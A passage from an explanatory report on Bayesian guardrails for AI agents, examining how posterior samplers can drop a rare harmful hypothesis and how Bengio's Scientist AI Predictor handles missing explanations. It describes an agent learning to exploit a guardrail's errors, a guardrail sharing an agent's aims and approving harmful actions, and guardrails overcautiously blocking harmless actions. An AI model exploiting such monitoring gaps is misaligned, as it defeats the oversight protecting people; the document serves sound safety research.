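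Averaging five independently trained networks gave higher coverage than the average single network, but the combination could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different resampling of the data did not always help. Samplers can therefore exclude too much even at ordinary confidence levels, though these results do not measure losses as small as K. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to these results and argues that underconfidence is much less harmful in science than overconfidence, which can lead researchers to reject a true hypothesis.

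Coverage tests also take a lot of computation for samplers that learn the posterior for only one dataset, as the GFlowNets for causal graphs do, because each test dataset requires a new training run. Hermans and colleagues used 300 datasets for such methods, and the evaluation took about 2,800 processor-days per method, compared with about 200 processor-days for methods that train one network for all datasets. The test result describes the training procedure in general, so the particular sampler inside a guardrail could still have dropped K.

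### Tests that focus on the observed data

Newer checks focus on datasets like the observed one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) draws hypotheses from the sampler's posterior for the observed data instead of from the prior. It then generates new data from each hypothesis, runs the sampler again on the observed and new data together, and compares ranks as before.

Posterior SBC can find faults that the average over the prior hides. In one test of two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a model with 50 groups of observations, ordinary SBC found no problem with either after 500 rounds. Posterior SBC then showed that one version was unreliable on one dataset and the other on a second.

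Posterior SBC cannot detect that a sampler always omits a hypothesis K. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased method would remain consistent as more data arrives, but a sampler that omits K can do so. If it handles all other hypotheses correctly, it gives the exact posterior for a prior in which K has probability zero. It never generates data from K, and its later draws agree with its earlier ones, so it passes the test.

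One of their examples, a model of lynx and hare populations, comes close to this situation. Its posterior had one mode with most of the mass and another with very little. Some Markov chains got stuck in the light mode, so the researchers started the chains in the heavy one. Posterior SBC then indicated good calibration. Leaving out the light mode was reasonable for estimating population growth, but a guardrail might need it.

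*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends several other local tests, which check calibration for particular observations. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that local tests can diagnose problems that global ones miss but need more simulations, sometimes more than researchers can run. For a known catastrophic hypothesis, planting it in the simulated data is more efficient because every dataset then tests whether the sampler misses it.

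### Why counting modes says little about K

Many GFlowNet benchmarks, including those of Hu et al. and Chen et al., count only modes with equal or high rewards. The Gaussian mixture in *Beyond ELBOs* also had equal weights. Even if a benchmark with 60 equal modes also counted a hypothesis with 1/99 of their reward, a sampler that missed only that hypothesis would still find 60 of 61 modes.

Some benchmarks have so many modes that each one holds little probability. In a grid with 1,024 equal modes, each has at most about 0.1 percent, less than K has. But each of those modes has the highest reward available, so training strongly encourages a network that finds one to return to it, whereas K's main alternative has 99 times K's reward.

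Counting also ignores how often the sampler draws a mode. Suppose a network gives a mode a probability of one in a million throughout a training run of 262 million paths, the budget that Younis and colleagues used. The network would visit the mode about 262 times, and the benchmark would count it as found. A guardrail that takes 300 draws from the network would miss it 99.97 percent of the time. If the count covers the entire run, it can also include modes that the network found early and later lost.

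### A test with a light, harmful mode

A better benchmark could use strings of 20 bits, which the sampler builds from left to right. Five strings are modes, with weights of 0.8889, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Each of the other million or so strings has a reward of 10⁻¹², so together they make up about 0.000001 of the total. The mode with the lowest weight predicts a 0.9 probability of harm, and every other string predicts a probability of 0.

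The test should vary the distance between modes. Each light mode differs from the heaviest mode by one bit in the first version, four in the second and eight in the third. There are 20, 4,845 and 125,970 strings at these distances, so the search becomes much harder. The engineer should place the modes at random in each run and limit training to about 100,000 paths, so that the network cannot try every string. In another version, all the modes could follow a common rule, to test whether the network can predict a light mode from the heavier ones.

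The main result is the logarithm of the ratio between the sampler's probability for the harmful mode and the true one:

$$L=\log_{10}\frac{q_{\text{harmful}}}{p_{\text{harmful}}}$$

A correct sampler has L = 0, and one that draws the mode 100 times less often than it should has L = −2. Only one path leads to each string, so the engineer can calculate q exactly, however small it is, by multiplying the probabilities of the path's 20 steps.

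The next table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look at a separation of four bits. The middle columns give the log ratio for each light mode. The last column assumes a guardrail that takes 100,000 draws, scores them by their rewards, and uses the credible-set rule with α = 0.00005 and C = 0.001. The guardrail blocks the dangerous action if the harmful mode appears at least once.

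| Sampler (invented results) | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0001 (harmful) | Total variation | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.00 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| B | 0.00 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0.003 | 9.5% |
| C | +0.23 | +0.40 | +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.089 | over 99.9% |

Sampler A has the lowest total variation distance but would almost always allow the dangerous action. Sampler C fits the target worst overall but gives the harmful mode its correct probability, and the guardrail uses rewards to correct the other errors. If all three samplers had visited every mode at some point in training, they would have the same mode count.

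The pass mark depends on how many draws the guardrail can make. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the harmful mode in 100,000 draws, the sampler must give it a probability of at least 0.00003, so L must be at least −0.52. The engineer should report L for every run, because an average can hide a complete failure. Nine runs with L = 0 and one with L = −5 average −0.5, which would pass even though one of the ten samplers would almost certainly miss the harmful mode.

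## Operating the guardrail when hypotheses may still be missing

A guardrail must approve or block each proposed action even when its sampler may be missing an important hypothesis. Engineers can search for hypotheses that predict harm from that particular action, reserve some probability for hypotheses nobody has found, add hypotheses from other sources, or withhold approval when the evidence is too weak. These measures help, but some of them also block many harmless actions, and they can still miss a dangerous hypothesis. The fullest theoretical proposal for such a guardrail, published in July 2026, relies on safety margins and abstention to handle errors, but its safety argument does not cover honest mistakes such as dropping a hypothesis.

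### Searching for harm from the proposed action

An ordinary posterior sampler spends most of its draws on hypotheses that are probable but harmless. For a decision about action a, the guardrail can instead draw each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior times the harm it predicts:

$$p_a(h)=\frac{P(h\mid D)\,f_h(a)}{\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid D)\,f_{h'}(a)}$$

In the tank example, this raises K's share of the draws from 1 percent to 98.9 percent. The denominator, 0.0091, is the average harm that the average-harm rule compares with C.

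Engineers use the same idea, called importance sampling, to estimate the probability of rare failures. They draw the important cases more often than they really occur, then divide each result by how much more often they drew it. With ordinary posterior draws, it would take about 9,700 draws to estimate the average harm in the tank example with a typical error of 10 percent, because only one draw in 100 is K. If q(h) is the probability with which another sampler draws h, the guardrail can average this quantity instead:

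$$\frac{P(h\mid D)\,f_h(a)}{q(h)}$$

When q is exactly the harm-weighted distribution, this ratio is 0.0091 for every hypothesis, so one draw would be enough. The guardrail has rewards rather than posterior probabilities, however. Using R(h) in place of P(h | D) gives 0.9099, which the guardrail must divide by the total reward, 100, and it has to estimate that total separately. The division by q(h) is essential because averaging the predicted harm over the harm-weighted draws without it would give 0.89 instead of 0.0091.

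Harm weighting also makes a missing K easier to detect. Losing K reduces the total reward only from 100 to 99, but it reduces the harm-weighted total from 0.9099 to 0.0099, a factor of 92. An independent estimate of the harm-weighted total could still reveal the loss even if it were 60 times too low, as Xu's simple annealing estimate was for an ordinary target. But if the independent method also misses K, its estimate will match the faulty sampler's.

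The main difficulty is that every action has its own target, and retraining a network for each one would be far too slow for a guardrail that has to answer while an agent waits. One network could take the action as an input and learn all the targets together, but it might do badly on actions unlike those in its training. Keeping a library of every hypothesis that any search has found would take less computation. The guardrail can compute each hypothesis's reward once, because the reward depends only on the data, and then needs only a new harm prediction for each new action. It can then start local searches from the most alarming entries.

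In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues suggest finding a cautious hypothesis by sampling at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises the target to the power 1/T, so a T below 1 concentrates the draws on the hypotheses with the largest products of reward and harm. At T = 0.5, K's share of the harm-weighted draws rises to 99.99 percent. The reward has to be multiplied by the harm before the power is applied, because squaring the reward alone would cut K's share to 0.01 percent.

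A low temperature suits the cautious-hypothesis rule, which needs only the hypothesis with the largest product. But it can make the search miss what the credible-set rule needs, which is any sufficiently plausible hypothesis that predicts a harm probability above C. If the rival predicted a harm probability of 0.02 and C were 0.05, the rival's product would be larger than K's, and cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 would cut K's share from 31 percent to 0.04 percent. For the credible-set rule, the search should skip hypotheses that predict a harm probability below C and draw the rest in proportion to their posteriors.

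Cooling also makes it harder for a Markov chain to move between modes. If a hypothesis on the way to K has a thousandth of the current one's weight, the chain accepts the move once in 1,000 attempts at T = 1 but once in a million at T = 0.5. Annealing reduces this problem by starting at a high temperature and cooling gradually.

The search can still miss K, because harm weighting makes K easier to reach only if the hypotheses on the way to it also predict harm. An intermediate graph that gives a harm probability of 0.9 gains a factor of 9,000 relative to the rival, but one that gives 0.0001 gains nothing. If K is a dozen arrows away and the graphs in between explain the data badly and predict little harm, K is as hard to reach as before. The search may also waste draws on implausible hypotheses that predict harm. A million hypotheses with a reward of 0.000001 each, all predicting certain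 harm, would together outweigh K and reduce its share to 47 percent.

An accurate harm-weighted search leads to the same decisions as an exact posterior, so it adds no overcaution. But the guardrail's rule may itself be too cautious. In the exploding bandit, for example, the credible-set rule with a low α rejected almost every arm even though the posterior was exact.

### Reserving probability for unseen hypotheses

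The guardrail can also assume the worst about whatever its sampler has missed. Let u be the total posterior probability of the missing hypotheses, and let $\hat A$ be the average harm over the rest. The true average has two parts:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,f_h(a)=(1-u)\,\hat A+\sum_{h\ \text{missing}}P(h\mid D)\,f_h(a)$$

No hypothesis can predict a harm probability above 1, so the last sum is at most u. This gives the reserve bound:

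$$\text{average harm}\le(1-u)\,\hat A+u$$

The bound assumes that the sampler has the right proportions among the hypotheses it finds. If those proportions are off by up to t in total variation distance, the estimate $\hat A$ can be too low by up to t, and the bound becomes $(1-u)(\hat A+t)+u$.

The action passes only if the bound is at most C, so $\hat A$ must be at most (C − u)/(1 − u). Once u exceeds C, this limit is negative and the guardrail rejects every action, however low its estimated harm. The table shows the results for the tank example when the sampler has dropped K and estimates the harm at 0.0001.

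| Reserve u | Bound on average harm | Decision at C = 0.001 | Decision at C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | accept | accept |
| 0.0005 | 0.0006 | accept | accept |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | reject | accept |
| 0.1 | 0.1001 | reject | reject |

The correct reserve is 0.01, K's posterior. At C = 0.001, this reserve blocks every action, not only the dangerous one. An engineer who set u to 0.0005 to keep the guardrail usable would let the dangerous action through.

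The bound is therefore only as reliable as the value used for u. The Good–Turing estimate cannot be used for u because it describes only the sampler's own distribution. Proven limits on the total reward of unexamined hypotheses are rarely available.

A less severe assumption about the missing hypotheses would let the guardrail accept more useful actions. If none of them gives the action a harm probability above m, the reserve adds only u × m. With m = 0.05 and C = 0.001, the guardrail could accept some actions with a reserve of up to 0.02. The assumption might be reasonable for an action that people can quickly reverse, but it requires knowing something about hypotheses that nobody has seen.

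The reserve works even less well with the other two rules. Suppose the guardrail treats the reserve as one more hypothesis, with posterior u, under which harm is certain. The credible-set rule then rejects every action once u reaches α. In the tank example without K, the cautious-hypothesis rule rejects the action once u exceeds about 0.0001, the largest product among the remaining hypotheses.

### Adding hypotheses from people and other models

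A sampler may miss an explanation that an experienced operator would think of immediately. If the operator suspects hypothesis K, that high pressure ruptures tanks, the engineer can write it as a graph and score it like any other hypothesis. The guardrail does not require an estimate of how likely the operator was to suggest K.

For the average-harm rule, adding a hypothesis h to a sampler that covers a total reward of Z gives:

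$$\frac{Z\hat A+R(h)\,f_h(a)}{Z+R(h)}$$

With Z = 99 and $\hat A$ = 0.0001, adding K gives the correct average, (0.0099 + 0.9)/100 ≈ 0.0091. The engineer should check that the sampler does not already cover the hypothesis, because if it does, the hypothesis would be counted twice.

Weighting hypotheses by prior times likelihood keeps people from dominating the result just by making many alarming suggestions. It also penalises explanations tailored to the data, because each special condition lengthens the description and lowers the prior. But this protection works only if every hypothesis is written in the same formal language. A warning in ordinary prose has no likelihood until someone turns it into a model that predicts the data.

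Language models could suggest hypotheses faster than people can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* included a short-term plan for doing something like this. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post critical of the wider proposal, interprets the plan as training a language model to hypothesise what might go wrong with a user's request, and welcomes it as practically useful. If several models are used, the independence of their failures matters more than the number of models. If three sources each miss K half the time, all three miss it one time in eight if their failures are independent, but half the time if they share the same blind spot. Models trained on much the same text may well share one.

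Extra hypotheses can make the guardrail too cautious, especially under the credible-set rule, where a single plausible hypothesis that predicts harm blocks the action. For example, a hypothesis might predict harm whenever people do not understand what is happening. It is short, so it has a fairly high prior, and it could block most of what a capable agent proposes.

The mentor that Bengio and colleagues suggest as a remedy for overcaution could discredit some of these warnings by demonstrating that an action is harmless. Suppose a mistaken hypothesis has posterior probability 0.01 and assigns a routine action a 0.5 probability of harm, while its rival assigns almost none. Each harmless demonstration halves the mistaken hypothesis's odds, so two remove it from a credible set with α = 0.005. If it instead assigns a harm probability of 0.002, which is still twice the threshold of 0.001, removing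 it takes about 350 demonstrations. Demonstrations cannot discredit a warning about harm that would appear only years later, and nobody should demonstrate an action that might be catastrophic.

### Abstaining or asking a person

If the missing hypotheses hold at most u of the posterior probability, the true average harm lies between $(1-u)\hat A$ and $(1-u)\hat A+u$. The guardrail can accept the action if the whole range is at or below C, reject it if the whole range is above C, and refer it to a person otherwise. In the tank example with K missing and u = 0.01, the range is 0.0001 to 0.0101. If C = 0.001, the guardrail would refer the action to a person, because the range extends both below and above C.

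A sampler's own uncertainty is a poor trigger for referral, because a sampler that has dropped K shows the least uncertainty where it is wrong. Signals from outside the sampler are better triggers. The guardrail could refer an action when independently trained samplers disagree, when a separate search finds a well-supported hypothesis that the sampler almost never draws, or when the agent has already had several similar proposals rejected.

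In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the Scientist AI would estimate how far to trust each of its answers and could reject questions it cannot answer reliably. He has a method for training this estimate, but said that the formal guarantees do not depend on it. When asked whether the system might always answer "I don't know", he replied that it would give probabilities far from 0 and 1 where the data were insufficient. He prefers this to the overconfidence of current models.

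People can review only a limited number of cases, and they may start approving referrals by habit if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and the guardrail refers 1 percent of them, including the dangerous one. Reviewers then see 99 harmless actions and one dangerous one each day. If the sampler has dropped K, the guardrail's explanation will describe the rival, so reviewers also need the original data and a list of hypotheses from other sources to have a better chance of noticing the danger.

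Refusing an action can also be unsafe. If opening the valve is the normal way to cool the tank, leaving it shut may cause the accident. The July 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action.

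### How the 2026 Predictor handles missing explanations

That paper develops the inference part of the Scientist AI proposal. The system's central component, the Predictor, is a network that estimates the probability of one statement given another. The statements are in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and training aims to make the estimates match the Bayesian posterior. A preparation step labels most of the data as claims someone made, so the Predictor treats "the inspector wrote that the tank is safe" as evidence about the tank rather than a fact about it.

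The Predictor can answer a question without drawing complete hypotheses. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a small set of unobserved statements that might help answer the question. The Predictor draws truth values for these statements and answers the question given those values. The final estimate is the average of the answers over several such sets. For example, the Explainer might propose "high pressure ruptures the tank". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.01, and gives harm a probability of 0.9 when the statement is true and 0.0001 when it is false, the average probability of harm is again 0.0091.

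An important explanation can be missed at several points. The Explainer may never propose the statement, and the answer then depends on whether the Predictor's direct estimate already accounts for it. The Predictor may also assign it far too low a probability. Even if both components work correctly, a statement with probability 0.01 has an 82 percent chance of being false in all 20 draws, and the estimate is then 0.0001. Weighting the true and false cases by their probabilities, instead of drawing truth values at random, would avoid this last problem.

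Whenever a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. If an engineer once wrote that high pressure could rupture the tank, the system has to give that possibility a probability when it explains what the engineer wrote. This requirement keeps the Explainer from omitting explanations that people have already put forward, but it doesn't cover explanations that nobody has written down.

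The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose the same rule checked the valve action, and the probability of harm with the valve shut were 0.0001. Opening the valve would raise the log-odds by 4.5 if the hypotheses included K, but by zero if K were missing, so no positive limit would then block the action.

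Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimate. If the estimate is within δ of the posterior, requiring it to be below C − δ ensures that the harm probability is below C. Like the lowered threshold for the average-harm rule, this margin cannot cover the loss of K when C is 0.001. The argument also allows a small probability that the error is larger than δ, and a missing catastrophic hypothesis could be one of those exceptions. The paper recommends abstaining when uncertainty is large and lists an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error as future work.

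### Epistemic caution and rare overconfidence

The paper's term for avoiding unjustified confidence is epistemic caution. Let Q be the Predictor's answer to a question, P the true posterior probability, and ρ a small number. The answer counts as a failure if it is much closer to 0 or 1 than the posterior justifies:

$$Q<\frac{\rho}{2}\ \text{and}\ P>\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q>1-\frac{\rho}{2}\ \text{and}\ P<1-\rho$$

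In the tank example, a Predictor that has lost K outputs 0.0001 when the posterior probability of harm is 0.0091. This counts as a failure with ρ = 0.005, because the output is below 0.0025 and the posterior is above 0.005. It would not count as one with ρ = 0.01, because the posterior is below ρ. A test of epistemic caution for catastrophic harms therefore needs a ρ well below the values that might seem strict in other settings.

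A training process is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among questions asked in deployment approaches zero as training continues. To prove that training meets this definition, the paper assumes that the share of questions with errors above any fixed size approaches zero. Every failure involves an error larger than ρ/2, so the share of failures must approach zero too. The result therefore depends on training converging to the posterior on nearly all questions, which mode dropping, for example, could prevent.

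Even if training converges, the definition limits how often failures occur but not how much harm each one does. Suppose failures make up at most one in 100,000 answers and an agent's actions generate a million questions. The Predictor could then be badly overconfident ten times, and all ten could concern catastrophic actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident answers to rare questions may remain after any finite amount of training. They compare these to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests new conditions.

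The definition measures failures over a fixed distribution of questions, but an agent can make rare questions common. If it learns which proposals pass, it may keep returning to the ones the Predictor misjudges. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect and a determined agent can find its errors. He would instead train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit areas where the guardrail is uncertain. Joint training does not protect a guardrail attached to someone else's agent, which is the first use he proposes for the Predictor.

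### What the safety theorem leaves out

The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor whose answers steer events towards harm. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. The bound is:

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

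Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it answers.

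Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. Suppose this would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns per user, and 1 percent of Predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They assume independence only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't require it.

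One error is enough in the tank example. By the same arithmetic, 1 percent of Predictors would make that error, so the bound would offer little reassurance. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, also says that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. A sampler that drops K because training never reached K makes this kind of honest mistake.

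A missing hypothesis can also cause coordinated errors without any hidden goal. If K is absent, the guardrail will misjudge every tank K applies to, always in the same direction. Ten thousand wrong answers may then have a single cause, so multiplying 10,000 small probabilities would greatly understate the risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the relevant errors barely changed the loss. Dropping K may be such an error, since it raises the reverse KL by only about 0.01 nats. However, they require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which could make omitting K increase the loss more.

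The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own predictions. If the data contain too little evidence of a hazard, the posterior may predict that a dangerous action is safe, and the paper leaves this problem open. It suggests testing its claims by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

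### The authors' reasons and their critics

The paper concentrates on hidden goals because a guardrail that shares an agent's aims could deliberately approve harmful actions. Bengio compares such a guardrail to a corrupt prison guard. More data and compute should reduce unintentional errors, but they would not necessarily make this kind of guardrail safer. The paper presents its accuracy claims as limits that the system approaches with enough data and computation, as is common in learning theory, and relies on margins and abstention to handle the remaining errors. It argues that approximation errors would show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty, but a dropped hypothesis may not increase either.

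Bengio presents the guardrail as a partial solution. He told 80,000 Hours that adding it to companies' existing monitors would reduce the risk somewhat and give researchers time to build a safe agent. An early version might start from an existing language model, which would be much cheaper than training from scratch but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which responds to the earlier proposal rather than the July paper, argues that the system may not be able to learn the right explanations at all, because data cannot identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or experiments. If pressure readings and ruptures occur together, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before effects. The post's author answered that this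 would not solve much.

Bengio answered in the interview that the system can learn without acting, from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also help people choose informative experiments, with a guardrail checking that they are safe. The objection still matters for the sampler because, if the data cannot distinguish between several causal explanations, each retains some posterior probability and the sampler has more modes to cover.

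The post also warns that a system without goals could still give dangerous advice. For example, it might answer a question about how to cure cancer with steps that include building an AI agent. The July paper's guardrail would check the consequences of releasing such an answer, but it relies on the same Predictor and could miss the same hazard.

A network may also encode information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it has to state its reasons in ordinary language, but Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem. Evidence for K could influence the hidden layers without appearing in any explanation, and this would not be a failure under the definition of epistemic caution.

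*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system and proposes supplementing its predictions with varied and partly independent controls. For example, a pressure-relief device on the tank could prevent a rupture even if the sampler had never drawn K.
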